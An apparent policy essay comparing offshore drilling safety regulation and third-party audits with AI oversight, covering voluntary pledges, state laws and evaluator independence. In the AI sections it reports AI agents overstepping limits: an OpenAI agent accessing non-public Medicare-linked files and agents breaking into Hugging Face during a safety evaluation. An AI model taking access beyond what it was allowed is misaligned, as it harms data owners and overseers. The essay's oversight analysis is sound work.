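BOEMRE also added duties that RP 75 had lacked or left vague. Operators had to send the results of their safety audits to the regulator, check that contractors had the skills for the job, and include mobile rigs in their safety programmes while the rigs were drilling. BOEMRE could cite operators that broke the rule, seek fines in dangerous cases, or take away their right to operate. It estimated that an operator with little activity and no programme would pay $147,000 to set one up and $80,000 a year to maintain it. In 2013 the regulator extended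 the rule and gave every offshore worker the authority to stop unsafe work.

### Britain after Piper Alpha

Britain had already made a similar change, also after a disaster. On 6 July 1988, gas leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, and exploded. The day shift had removed a safety valve from the pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The fire spread to the pipelines that linked the platform to its neighbours, and 167 people died.

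A judge, Lord Cullen, led a public inquiry and reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. The government accepted all of them and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

Under the new rules, an operator had to write a safety case for each installation, identifying the major hazards and showing that it had controlled them. It could not run the installation unless the Health and Safety Executive accepted the case. The rules came into force on 31 May 1993, the same month that API published RP 75. Both were meant to make companies think systematically about what could go wrong, but only the British rules required someone outside the company to accept the result.

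The British rules took almost five years to arrive, much longer than the American rule took after Macondo, because Britain had to work out a new system first. The United States could see the result without having had the accident itself. In 1994 MMS even considered requiring a plan for each deepwater site, close to a safety case, that would "compel an operator to explain" how it would keep operations safe. But in 1997 it kept SEMP voluntary in deep water, as everywhere else. The commission noted in *Changing Business as Usual* that many of the companies that drilled in the Gulf were already used to such systems in the North Sea and Canada.

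### Whether the delay caused the blowout

There is some reason to think a mandatory rule could have helped prevent the Macondo blowout, though the record does not show that it would have. The commission found that BP, Transocean and Halliburton communicated poorly about risks, and that people on the rig made critical decisions without fully understanding how much depended on those decisions. The SEMS rule deals with failures like these by requiring operators to analyse hazards, control changes and check on their contractors.

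But BP was among the largest operators in the Gulf, and BOEMRE assumed that all such operators already had a programme. If so, the rule would have required little of BP on paper beyond what it was already supposed to be doing. Transocean also had a safety management system. Reviewers surveyed the Deepwater Horizon's crew in mid-March 2010, five weeks before the explosion, and judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Yet 46% of those surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

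Comments on the 2009 proposal closed seven months before the blowout on 20 April 2010, and the proposal gave companies a year to comply, so even a prompt final rule would probably not have been in full effect by then. A rule adopted in the mid-1990s would have had a better chance of making a difference, because the regulator would have had about 15 years to find out which systems existed only on paper.

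MMS had few engineers and probably could not have used those years well. The National Academies also found that both industry and government had wrongly trusted the blowout preventer as a fail-safe. Regulators who shared that belief might well have approved programmes that relied on it. Safety cases do not prevent every blowout. Australia required them for offshore platforms before the Montara blowout of 2009, although a separate authority with little expertise supervised the wells there.

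The delay is much better evidence about the voluntary approach. Companies asked for time to show that they would adopt the programme voluntarily, but nearly half did not. Then, shortly before the worst loss of well control in American history, their trade associations told the regulator that a mandatory programme would do little to improve well control.

### AI pledges from 2023 to 2026

The voluntary period for AI began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made promises to the Biden White House. They said they would share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft, and test models before release, including with outside experts. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made similar promises that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out at the time that signatories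 faced no punishment for breaking their promises.

In October 2023 President Biden went further and ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order is much easier to undo than a regulation like the SEMS rule, which an agency can normally withdraw only through another public rulemaking. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by February 2025, but several missed the deadline.

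The Trump administration has mostly relied on cooperation. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on security, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). In August officials reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but the White House refused to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). By contrast, MMS consulted openly on SEMP, and anyone could buy a copy of RP 75.

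The most prominent promise so far is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

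The accord had no deadlines until the White House met with the companies on 3 December. Besides the deadlines of 31 December for the external auditor and 31 January for the minimum internal standards, CNA reported two others. Each company agreed to announce by the end of the year how it will put controls in place to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Each also "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review compliance.

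The last promise is worded more weakly than the others, like a "should" among several "shalls". Oddly, a company also has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to check. Starting early might help the auditor learn how the company works, but if the auditor also helps write the standards, it will later be checking its own work.

The dates are still an improvement, because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that no company faces a penalty for missing a date. The White House has also set no date for itself, whereas MMS promised in 1994 to decide after two years whether companies had done enough, though it then postponed the decision. The accord's signatories also have no common text like RP 75 against which anyone could measure them.

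Some companies have made promises that go beyond the accord, as with the Paris call and Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company can legally drop such promises unless it has written them into a framework that a state requires it to follow.

### Australia and the Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files linked to an older data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident also affected other federal and state data stores, according to iTnews. It was not disclosed until late September. The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. Neither iTnews nor the law firm Piper Alderman, which published an analysis of the government's response, reports that patients' records were among the files.

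On 10 November the government announced that it would make safety and security rules mandatory for every frontier AI company that operates in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". Companies would have to do six things:

- maintain security while developing and running their models
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
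- publish their safety frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The government also accepted the 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One was to consider mandatory deadlines for reporting misbehavior by AI systems.

Australia had consulted on compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, but its national plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead. Less than a year later, ministers changed course about six weeks after the disclosure. It helped that a parliamentary committee had already recommended all six duties in a letter of 12 October, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

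This case is more encouraging than the offshore one because it did not take deaths to make the government act. But so far Australia has only announced a plan. Piper Alderman points out that there is no draft bill, start date or definition of which companies or incidents would count. MMS was at roughly this stage in July 1991, when it had published a list of what a safety programme should contain and invited comments. The offshore companies responded by asking for time. AI companies could do the same during the Australian consultation, particularly if the SAFA standards are ready by then to offer as a substitute.

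### Laws passed before a disaster

Legislators in Europe, California and New York passed their laws before any incident like the Medicare one, so governments do not always wait for an accident. The table compares these laws with the Australian plan.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties for frontier developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can fine since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
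| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Australia's plan | Announced, not drafted | The six duties above | Not set |

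Like the SEMS rule, SB 53 made a voluntary practice compulsory. Companies were already publishing safety frameworks, and California required them to publish these frameworks and made it illegal to ignore them. A developer writes its own programme, as an offshore operator does, and can be penalised for not following it. It can still drop a promise by changing its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to do so quietly.

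The penalties for AI developers are much weaker than those for offshore oil companies, which can lose their right to operate. The framework duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

Industry opposition had already weakened these laws by the time they passed. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the governor negotiated them down. In Europe, the French, German and Italian governments argued unsuccessfully in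 November 2023 that the most general AI models should be subject only to codes of conduct, much as API had argued for SEMP.

After Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, BOEMRE adopted a stronger rule than the one it had proposed. Disasters weaken opposition to regulation, which is probably the main reason so many safety laws follow them. They also give lawmakers information about what a law should cover. SB 53 mostly defines a critical incident as one that causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads files on a government website without hurting anyone probably falls outside this definition, so OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the Medicare incident, even though the law was in force in June 2026. The Australian government can now write a definition with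 that case in mind, but it may miss the next kind of incident.

The state laws are also open to federal challenge, a threat the offshore rule never faced because federal law governs drilling in deep American waters. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted some federal broadband money for states that do not comply, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a court struck down SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI would still have their published frameworks, but California could no longer fine the companies for violating them.

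## Who audits, who chooses the auditor and who pays

California can fine a developer for breaking its published safety framework, but somebody has to find the breach first. The offshore regulator had the same problem when it made SEMS programmes compulsory. An inspector can see whether a valve works, but judging whether a company manages its risks well takes different skills and more time. The regulator gave most of that work to private audit firms, which the oil companies choose and pay.

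### A SEMS audit from start to finish

The eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires an accredited firm to audit an operator's SEMS within two years of the programme's start and every three years after that. Suppose an operator with 20 platforms in the Gulf began its last audit on 1 March 2024. Its next audit must start by 1 March 2027. The operator hires a firm and writes a plan that names the facilities the auditors will visit. They must visit 15% of the operator's facilities, in this case three platforms. The operator must send the plan to BSEE, the offshore regulator, at least 30 days before the audit, which means by 30 January if the audit starts on 1 March. BSEE can change the list of facilities.

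The audit firm supplies the team leader, who cannot be affiliated with the operator, but the other members can be the operator's own staff. The team reads procedures and interviews people in the operator's offices, then goes offshore to see whether crews follow the procedures. It checks 17 elements, 13 from API's RP 75 and four from the regulator. The elements include analysing hazards, keeping equipment sound and giving workers the authority to stop unsafe work.

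The auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a deficiency, and they also record anything that could become one. Onward Auditing, one of the audit firms, circulates a draft report so that people can verify the findings before it issues the final version, according to its *Conformity Assessment Management System Manual* (2023).

The operator has 60 days after the audit team finishes to send the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) the report and a corrective action plan, which names the person responsible for fixing each deficiency. It then updates BSEE every 90 days until everything is fixed. BSEE can object to the plan, check the repairs, order another audit at the operator's expense or carry out an audit itself. If the operator's safety programme breaks the rules, BSEE can cite the operator, fine it, or begin the process of disqualifying it from operating offshore.

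The public sees much less than the regulator does. The rules do not require anyone to publish an audit report. BSEE publishes pooled findings. Its *Common Operator Deficiencies Discovered by Safety Environmental Management System (SEMS) Audits* (2020), for example, lists frequent problems from 41 operators' audits. BSEE also analyses each three-year round of audits, but the latest analysis does not say which company had which deficiencies, so a worker choosing between two employers or a fishing town near a platform cannot learn from it which operator did badly.

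### The accreditor and API

COS, the centre that API set up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, accredits the firms that do SEMS audits. World Oil (2022) reported that it had accredited five. BSEE received 50 audit reports in the round that ended in 2023, so five firms would have averaged ten audits each over about three years. A firm with that average would lose a tenth of its SEMS audits if it lost one client.

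COS also issues certificates to companies that want public recognition. In 2025 it certified HWCG Holdings, a consortium that responds to blowouts on the seabed, after an audit by CICS Americas, a COS-accredited firm (HSE Review's *HWCG Holdings awarded for Safety and Environmental Management System* (2025)). COS says it has since started offering certificates for offshore wind and for operations outside US waters.

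API or COS is therefore involved in almost every stage. API wrote RP 75, the main standard that auditors apply. COS wrote the documents on how auditors qualify, how they conduct an audit and how an accreditor should assess them, and BSEE has incorporated all three into federal law. In *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green 2015), API itself pointed out that the audits were based on a standard it had developed.

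William Reilly, who co-chaired the National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, told the Financial Times in January 2011 that the new safety body needed a different staff, name and physical location from API's. API's Erik Milito replied, in effect, that API had been writing standards since 1924 and had the expertise. *“Compromised” API Set for Key Safety Role* (Rowell, 2011), a post for a group that campaigns against the oil industry, reports both remarks. COS got its own name but remained part of API.

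Federal rules limit some conflicts of interest. An accreditor must be an independent third party approved by BSEE, meet an international standard for accreditors, and have procedures to avoid conflicts with the audit firms it assesses. BSEE can also audit the accreditor. The rules do not specifically address accreditors funded by the companies being audited, as COS is. BSEE does not require operators to join COS, so COS cannot use the audit requirement to recruit members.

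COS has done useful work, and BSEE's reports contain no evidence that it has accredited weak firms to please its members. Reports in the first round came in so many formats that BSEE could not compare them. COS later published a common format, and BSEE judged the fourth-round reports generally very good compared with earlier ones. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits COS with strengthening companies' safety systems, although it wants safety data to go to a body with no ties to an industry advocate. But an outsider cannot tell a careful accreditor from a lenient one without seeing the audits or repeating some of them.

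### Four rounds of audits

The first round of audits showed how companies behave when they think a bad result will hurt them. Marine Link reported that 72 of the 84 operators that had to complete an audit by 15 November 2013 did so. The National Academies' *Role of BSEE in Evaluating SEMS Programs* describes how the first rule let operators use their own qualified staff as auditors. Some reports consisted only of a completed checklist.

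BSEE also heard that some operators had run several audits to avoid reporting serious failings, according to *SEMS Program Summary* (Morris, 2014), an internal memorandum by the official in charge of offshore regulatory programmes. Morris did not say how many operators did this. Some evidently believed that BSEE would take any deficiency as proof of a bad programme, though it could equally be a sign of a thorough audit. Morris concluded that statistics from the first round of audits would be meaningless.

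In April 2013, before the first round of audits ended, BSEE issued a rule that gave operators until June 2015 to switch to accredited outside firms. The later rounds are easier to compare, and the figures below come from BSEE's (2024) analysis of the fourth.

| | Second round, 2014–17 | Third round, 2017–20 | Fourth round, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| Deficiencies per audit | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
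| Of these, in the five most troublesome elements | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| In the other twelve elements | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The five troublesome elements are hazard analysis, safe work practices, operating procedures, mechanical integrity (keeping critical equipment fit for use) and management of change. They are also the closest to the causes of a major accident. Companies improved in the other twelve, which include record-keeping and training, but did no better in these five in the fourth round than in the second. BSEE called this "stalled progress". It also found that the accident and pollution rates operators report each year had levelled off, and in some cases worsened.

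The figures are rough. For the fourth round, BSEE gives an average of 9.5 deficiencies for deepwater operators and 11.5 for shallow-water operators, which cannot both be right if the average for all operators was 7.8. Aging equipment also explains part of the trend. The median deepwater platform was less than 12 years old in 2012 and nearly 20 by the end of the fourth round, so auditors would have found more corrosion even if maintenance had stayed the same. A fall in deficiencies is also ambiguous, because companies could have become safer or auditors more lenient.

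Some of the praise in the reports suggests that auditors were lenient. They commended leaders' commitment, engagement and transparency in identical terms in 15 findings under one element and ten under another. BSEE noticed that certain auditors repeated very similar compliments in many of their reports, and doubted that these were much use to the companies. But the same auditors recorded hundreds of deficiencies, so they were not simply approving whatever their clients did.

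The biggest gap in the audits was their coverage of drilling rigs. By early 2023 auditors had visited about 84% of the production facilities in water deeper than 200 metres. But of the 48 drilling rigs and similar vessels working in US waters between January and March 2023, 24 had never had a SEMS audit, and only 13 had been audited in the fourth round. Operators argued that a newly hired rig had too few records to audit, or that a rig near the end of its contract was not worth auditing. BSEE thought its rules might not let it require these audits. The Deepwater Horizon was the sort of facility that these audits tend to miss, a hired rig finishing its work on a well before moving on.

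### What happens after a finding

A company should respond to a deficiency by asking why its system allowed the problem, but companies often repaired only the problem itself. BSEE classed 34% of the proposed fixes for mechanical integrity as remedial, meaning they dealt with the symptom. Only 5% included a way to check that the system kept working.

In one case auditors found lifting slings with illegible labels, so nobody knew how old the slings were or whether anyone had tested them. The operator removed them, which made the platform safer that day but did not explain how such slings had got there or prevent more from arriving. Another operator sent its investigators an email reminding them to include corrective actions in their reports. By contrast, one company changed its software to run a yearly review of whether crews followed the procedure for isolating machinery before repairs, and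 a later auditor could check whether that review had taken place.

In three of the 50 reports, auditors noted that an operator had not corrected deficiencies from earlier audits despite having had time to do so. BSEE said it should pay special attention to such cases and could use enforcement. It also proposed to warn company leaders that failing to fix a problem properly could lead to action against them. The rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic go further, allowing BSEE to shut down all or part of the operation if it is dissatisfied with the corrective plan.

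Auditors also work from an old edition of the standard. The fourth-round audits tested companies against the third edition of RP 75, from 2004, although API had issued a fourth edition in December 2019 that put more weight on managing risk and less on documents. BSEE wanted to adopt the new edition, but in August 2026 the regulation still cited RP 75 under its old title.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged BSEE, the regulator that reads the audit reports, with the bureau that leases the seabed to oil companies (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, lists better safety and efficiency among its reasons. Democrats and environmental groups said the merger undid a reform made after Deepwater Horizon. An agency that wants to lease more seabed may be slower to disqualify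 an operator because of an audit, though it is too early to know.

### Whether audits improve safety

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, examined this question in 2012, while the SEMS rules were new. Their committee concluded that audits alone "are not sufficient to improve safety", and that the operator has to spot trends and correct what it finds (National Academies). It thought that SEMS could become a paperwork exercise if the regulator measured only compliance. It also doubted that written programmes could create a safety culture by themselves. The Academies' next major report on the subject, in 2016, was on the industry's safety culture.

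The 2012 committee thought that a truly independent internal audit could work better than an outside one, because a company takes more responsibility for problems its own people find. It recommended that internal auditors be separate from the managers who run the facilities and report to the top of the company, though it acknowledged that small operators would not have enough staff for this. A year later, BSEE chose outside firms. This made the reports more reliable for the regulator, but the superficial repairs seem to confirm the committee's worry that companies would treat the audit as someone else's job.

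The committee also wanted the regulator to audit a sample of the audits, train or hire its own auditors and have an anonymous reporting channel. The full list is in the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023), an appendix to a later study of safety in the Gulf. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board criticised BSEE for relying on third parties when it had the power to inspect companies' programmes itself. The Board believed BSEE was giving up an important means of oversight. It also found that many companies had a SEMS but did not use it to manage their risks.

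Independent expertise was hard to find even for the study. Charles Williams, who had run COS until 2020 and was still its consultant, sat on the 2023 committee. The National Academies' *Disclosure of Unavoidable Conflicts of Interest* (2023) states that they could find nobody else with equivalent experience and no conflict. They disclosed the conflict and appointed him alongside other members, which is more transparent than having one expert with a conflict decide alone.

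None of this shows whether SEMS audits made drilling safer. Every operator had to have them, so there is no comparison group without audits. Evidence from Indian factories is a better test of what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year trial of a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

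They worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and chose 233 of them at random for the new system. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. In the first group, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory had no say over the money.
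- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The repeat measurements showed that 59% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while auditors under the old system had reported only 7%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories then cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

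Because the factories were assigned at random, the new rules almost certainly caused the difference. It is harder to say which rule mattered most, since the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. The result also depended on polluters expecting the regulator to act on a bad report, and without that expectation, honest readings might have changed nothing.

Offshore operators choose and pay their own auditors, as companies did under the old Gujarat system. The offshore system is better protected in other respects, because auditors need accreditation, the regulator can send its own people, and US audit firms have a reputation to lose. It would be wrong to assume that SEMS auditors falsify reports as often as those in Gujarat did. But the Gujarat regulator did not know how bad the problem was until someone repeated the measurements, and BSEE's analysis does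 not describe repeating any audits.

A SEMS audit would also be harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney emissions, because two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a hazard analysis was thorough. Checkers could still verify facts, such as whether a particular valve was inspected on the recorded date. Assigning auditors at random would be easier, since it would require only a list of auditors and a common fund to pay them.

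### Outside tests of AI models

Outside evaluators of AI models mostly test what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack, rather than how well its developer is managed. This is closer to testing a blowout preventer than to a SEMS audit of the operator. The developer usually decides who tests its model, when, and how much information the testers get.

METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs models to test, and developers don't have to provide them.

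The terms of access affect what an evaluator can publish. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR explained that OpenAI had given it confidential background information and access to the model's reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's report, which METR said was not true of its other published reports. Some review is reasonable when a document draws on trade secrets, and there is no sign that OpenAI suppressed a finding. But readers have to trust that it didn't, and the approval requirement would matter most if an evaluator found something serious.

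Auditors can scrutinize a company better when they have more access. METR could check Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research only because Anthropic let it read an unredacted risk report.

An AI evaluator's findings also have no fixed consequences. When a SEMS auditor finds a deficiency, the operator has 60 days to submit a plan to fix it, and the regulator can punish the operator if the plan is poor. An AI developer that receives a worrying test result decides for itself whether to delay, add safeguards or release the model. Governments that run tests have the same problem. The US testing centre can examine models under voluntary agreements but cannot block a release.

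Another risk is that a developer could commission tests from three evaluators and publicise the most favourable, much as some operators reportedly repeated their audits in the first SEMS round. Requiring developers to list every evaluation they commissioned, not just the results they chose to release, would remove most of this risk at little cost.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Ordinary pre-release testing gives outsiders limited time with a nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and see how staff use it before release. That matters because some of the harm described so far happened before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal safety evaluation, when the model had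 not been through any external approval that might have stopped them.

BSEE, the US offshore regulator, would not let its inspectors stay overnight on platforms, eat the operator's food or use its transport. The ban protected their independence, but it meant they left before they had seen much. In 2012 a National Academies committee asked BSEE to reconsider the ban so that inspectors could watch more of the work. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic will see a great deal, but over months they may come to share the assumptions of the people around them or hope for a job there.

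The value of these evaluators would depend on three conditions. The company should not be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding, they should be able to take a serious concern to a government body without its permission, and they should be free to publish at least a statement of what they asked to see and did not get. If the company controls dismissal, referral and publication, the evaluators will resemble the internal auditors that the 2012 committee described, who may still help the company improve but give the public little assurance. Rotating people every year would limit familiarity, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

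### Who will qualify AI auditors

The accord that six companies signed at the White House calls for external auditors by the end of December, but nobody has yet settled who is qualified to be one. SAFA would set standards for certifying outside auditors, according to Stan. COS has that role offshore, where BSEE approved it, can audit it, and can send its own staff to check an operator. SAFA would have fewer restraints, because its planners intend to launch it without government oversight.

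The market would also be smaller than the offshore one, where five audit firms had 50 operators to work for. A firm certified by SAFA would at first have three obvious clients, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would also run SAFA. An audit firm that offended one of them could lose a third of its potential customers and have reason to worry about its certificate.

In California, the 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. A registry can show who audited whom and how often people have complained about an auditor, but enrolling does not prove that a firm is competent. It works better alongside SB 813, under which the same agency will designate auditors and can withdraw the designation, because the agency could then act on complaints made through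 the registry.

A public agency acting as accreditor may lack people who understand frontier models. A similar lack of expertise led BSEE to rely on COS. The agency could follow BSEE's approach and approve a private accreditor, but bar any that AI developers fund. If the state paid for accreditation through a levy on developers, the cost would be small by the industry's standards.

Illinois has gone further than a register. Its SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, three times as often as the offshore rule, which seems right for a technology that changes so quickly. Developers can revise their frameworks several times a year, as Anthropic has, so even an annual auditor would have to decide which version to test the company against. The auditor should test against each version for the months it applied, because otherwise a company could loosen its policy just before the audit.

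Illinois has until 2028 to avoid BSEE's early mistakes. BSEE asked for audits before anyone had agreed on a report format, so the results of one round could not be compared. Accredited outside auditors became compulsory only in June 2015, almost five years after the first rule. If Illinois specifies the format, the minimum access and the auditor's qualifications before the first audits, the results from 2028 could serve as a baseline.

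### Offshore and AI audits compared

The table compares a SEMS audit with the arrangements for AI in early December 2026, including the main bill before Congress.

| | Offshore SEMS audit | Outside checks on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The operator, from firms that COS accredits | Usually the developer; under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose from firms that the government licenses |
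| Who pays | The operator | Varies: governments fund their own testing, METR says it takes no fee, and other evaluators may charge the developer |
| Access | Offices, records, staff and 15% of facilities; the regulator can change which ones | Whatever the developer grants |
| Criteria | RP 75 (2004 edition) and federal additions | Evaluators' own tests and developers' own frameworks; no common standard yet |
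| Publication | Full report to the regulator; pooled results to the public | Some reports appear, sometimes after the developer has reviewed them |
| Consequence | A corrective plan within 60 days, then possible citations, fines or disqualification | None automatic; the developer decides |

Offshore audits are stronger than AI evaluations in almost every row of the table. The exception is payment, where some AI evaluators have avoided a conflict of interest that the offshore system allows. Publication is mixed, because the public can read some evaluations of named AI models but not the SEMS audit of a named oil company.

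The Gujarat reforms would suit AI testing better than SEMS audits. A test of a model's abilities produces a score, like a reading from a chimney, and a second team can run the same test on the same model. Suppose an evaluator ran 50 tests and reported 10 of the results too favourably. If a public testing centre repeated 10 of the 50 tests, chosen at random, it would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one of the false results. With only five false results, the chance would be about 69%. An evaluator that knew this would have a strong reason to report accurately, as long as a false result would lose it future work.

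Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can test frontier models well, and developers would object to giving a new evaluator their secrets each year. A fixed panel of, say, six approved evaluators could reduce that objection. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the evaluators. Developers could no longer pick a friendly evaluator, and evaluators would no longer depend on one company's goodwill for their next contract.

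An independent body would have to run the fund and repeat the tests, because SAFA could do neither credibly while the companies being tested control it. The federal testing centre is the natural candidate, but it would need more money and more independence from the White House. Illinois or California could set up the fund without waiting for the federal government, but would probably have to hire outside experts to repeat the tests.

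## What companies report and share about incidents

A SEMS auditor visits an operator every three years. Between audits, most of what outsiders know about a company's safety comes from the accidents it reports. The oil industry has collected accident figures for 40 years, and they looked reassuring shortly before some of its worst disasters. AI developers share some information about threats with one another, but they publish no regular figures on their own accidents and near-misses.

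### How IOGP calculates its rates

IOGP, the London-based association of oil and gas producers, collects accident figures from its members every year, covering employees and contractors on land and at sea. Members do not have to take part (IOGP, 2026). For 2023, 58 of the 71 members that operate oil and gas fields sent in figures, according to a draft report (IOGP, 2026).

The best-known measure is the fatal accident rate, the number of deaths per 100 million hours worked:

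fatal accident rate = deaths ÷ hours worked × 100,000,000

In 2024 members reported 32 deaths in 4,159 million hours of work, according to JPT (2025), the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. That is 0.77 deaths per 100 million hours. At that rate, slightly fewer than one in 1,000 people who worked 2,000 hours a year for 50 years would die on the job.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so IOGP counts them per million hours worked. Its total recordable injury rate includes deaths and any injury that led to at least a day off work, restricted duties, or medical treatment.

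| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 27 | 32 | 52 |
| Hours worked (millions) | 3,291 | 4,159 | about 3,870 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| Recordable injuries per million hours | 0.84 | 0.81 | about 0.75 |

More workers died in 2024 than in 2023, but the fatal accident rate fell by 6% because IOGP members reported 26% more work hours. In 2025 the fatal accident rate rose by 75% while the injury rate fell by about 6%. Tom Frost (2026), IOGP's safety director, described the figures as "a call to action" in *Monthly Reflections June 2026*.

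A count of about 30 deaths can easily change by five or six from one year to the next by chance, so the difference between 27 and 32 means little. A rise of 20 is harder to attribute to chance. A few unusually deadly accidents do not explain it either, because the number of fatal incidents also nearly doubled, from 21 to 40.

IOGP's ratios do not support the idea that fewer minor injuries will mean fewer deaths. Safety managers often picture accidents as a triangle, with a few deaths at the top and many minor injuries at the bottom, but the proportions vary widely. In the draft report, the number of recordable injuries for each death ranged from 53 to 122 between 2016 and 2025. The ratio was lowest in 2025, when the injury rate was falling and the death rate was rising.

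### What the anonymous figures leave out

IOGP removes every reference to individual companies before it publishes safety data, according to its *Safety data reporting user guide* (2026). IOGP staff check the submissions and replace company names with codes, so even the member companies' experts who review the data do not know which companies submitted it.

Anonymity is useful because a company's lawyers might not let it describe a fatal accident under its own name. But, like BSEE's pooled audit findings, the published figures don't show which companies did badly. People outside IOGP also can't compare a company's submission with court records or news reports to see whether it left something out.

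The rates can also change when the set of reporting companies changes. Suppose companies report 27 deaths over 3,000 million hours of work, a rate of 0.9 per 100 million hours. If a company with lower-risk work then begins reporting and adds three deaths and 1,000 million hours, the rate drops to 0.75 although no company has become safer. This may have affected the real figures, since the hours in IOGP's database rose about 60% between 2022 and 2024, probably much faster than the industry grew.

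### The Life-Saving Rules

IOGP also uses its accident reports to write advice. It based its first Life-Saving Rules on 1,484 reports of fatal incidents, according to *Data driven update to industry Life-Saving Rules* (Carvalho, Walker and colleagues, 2020). In 2018 IOGP cut the original 18 rules to nine, which cover dangerous activities such as driving, entering confined spaces, working at height and bypassing safety controls. Each rule tells workers in plain language how to avoid being killed. IMCA, a trade body for marine contractors, has recommended that all its members adopt them (*The IOGP Life Saving Rules*, 2020).

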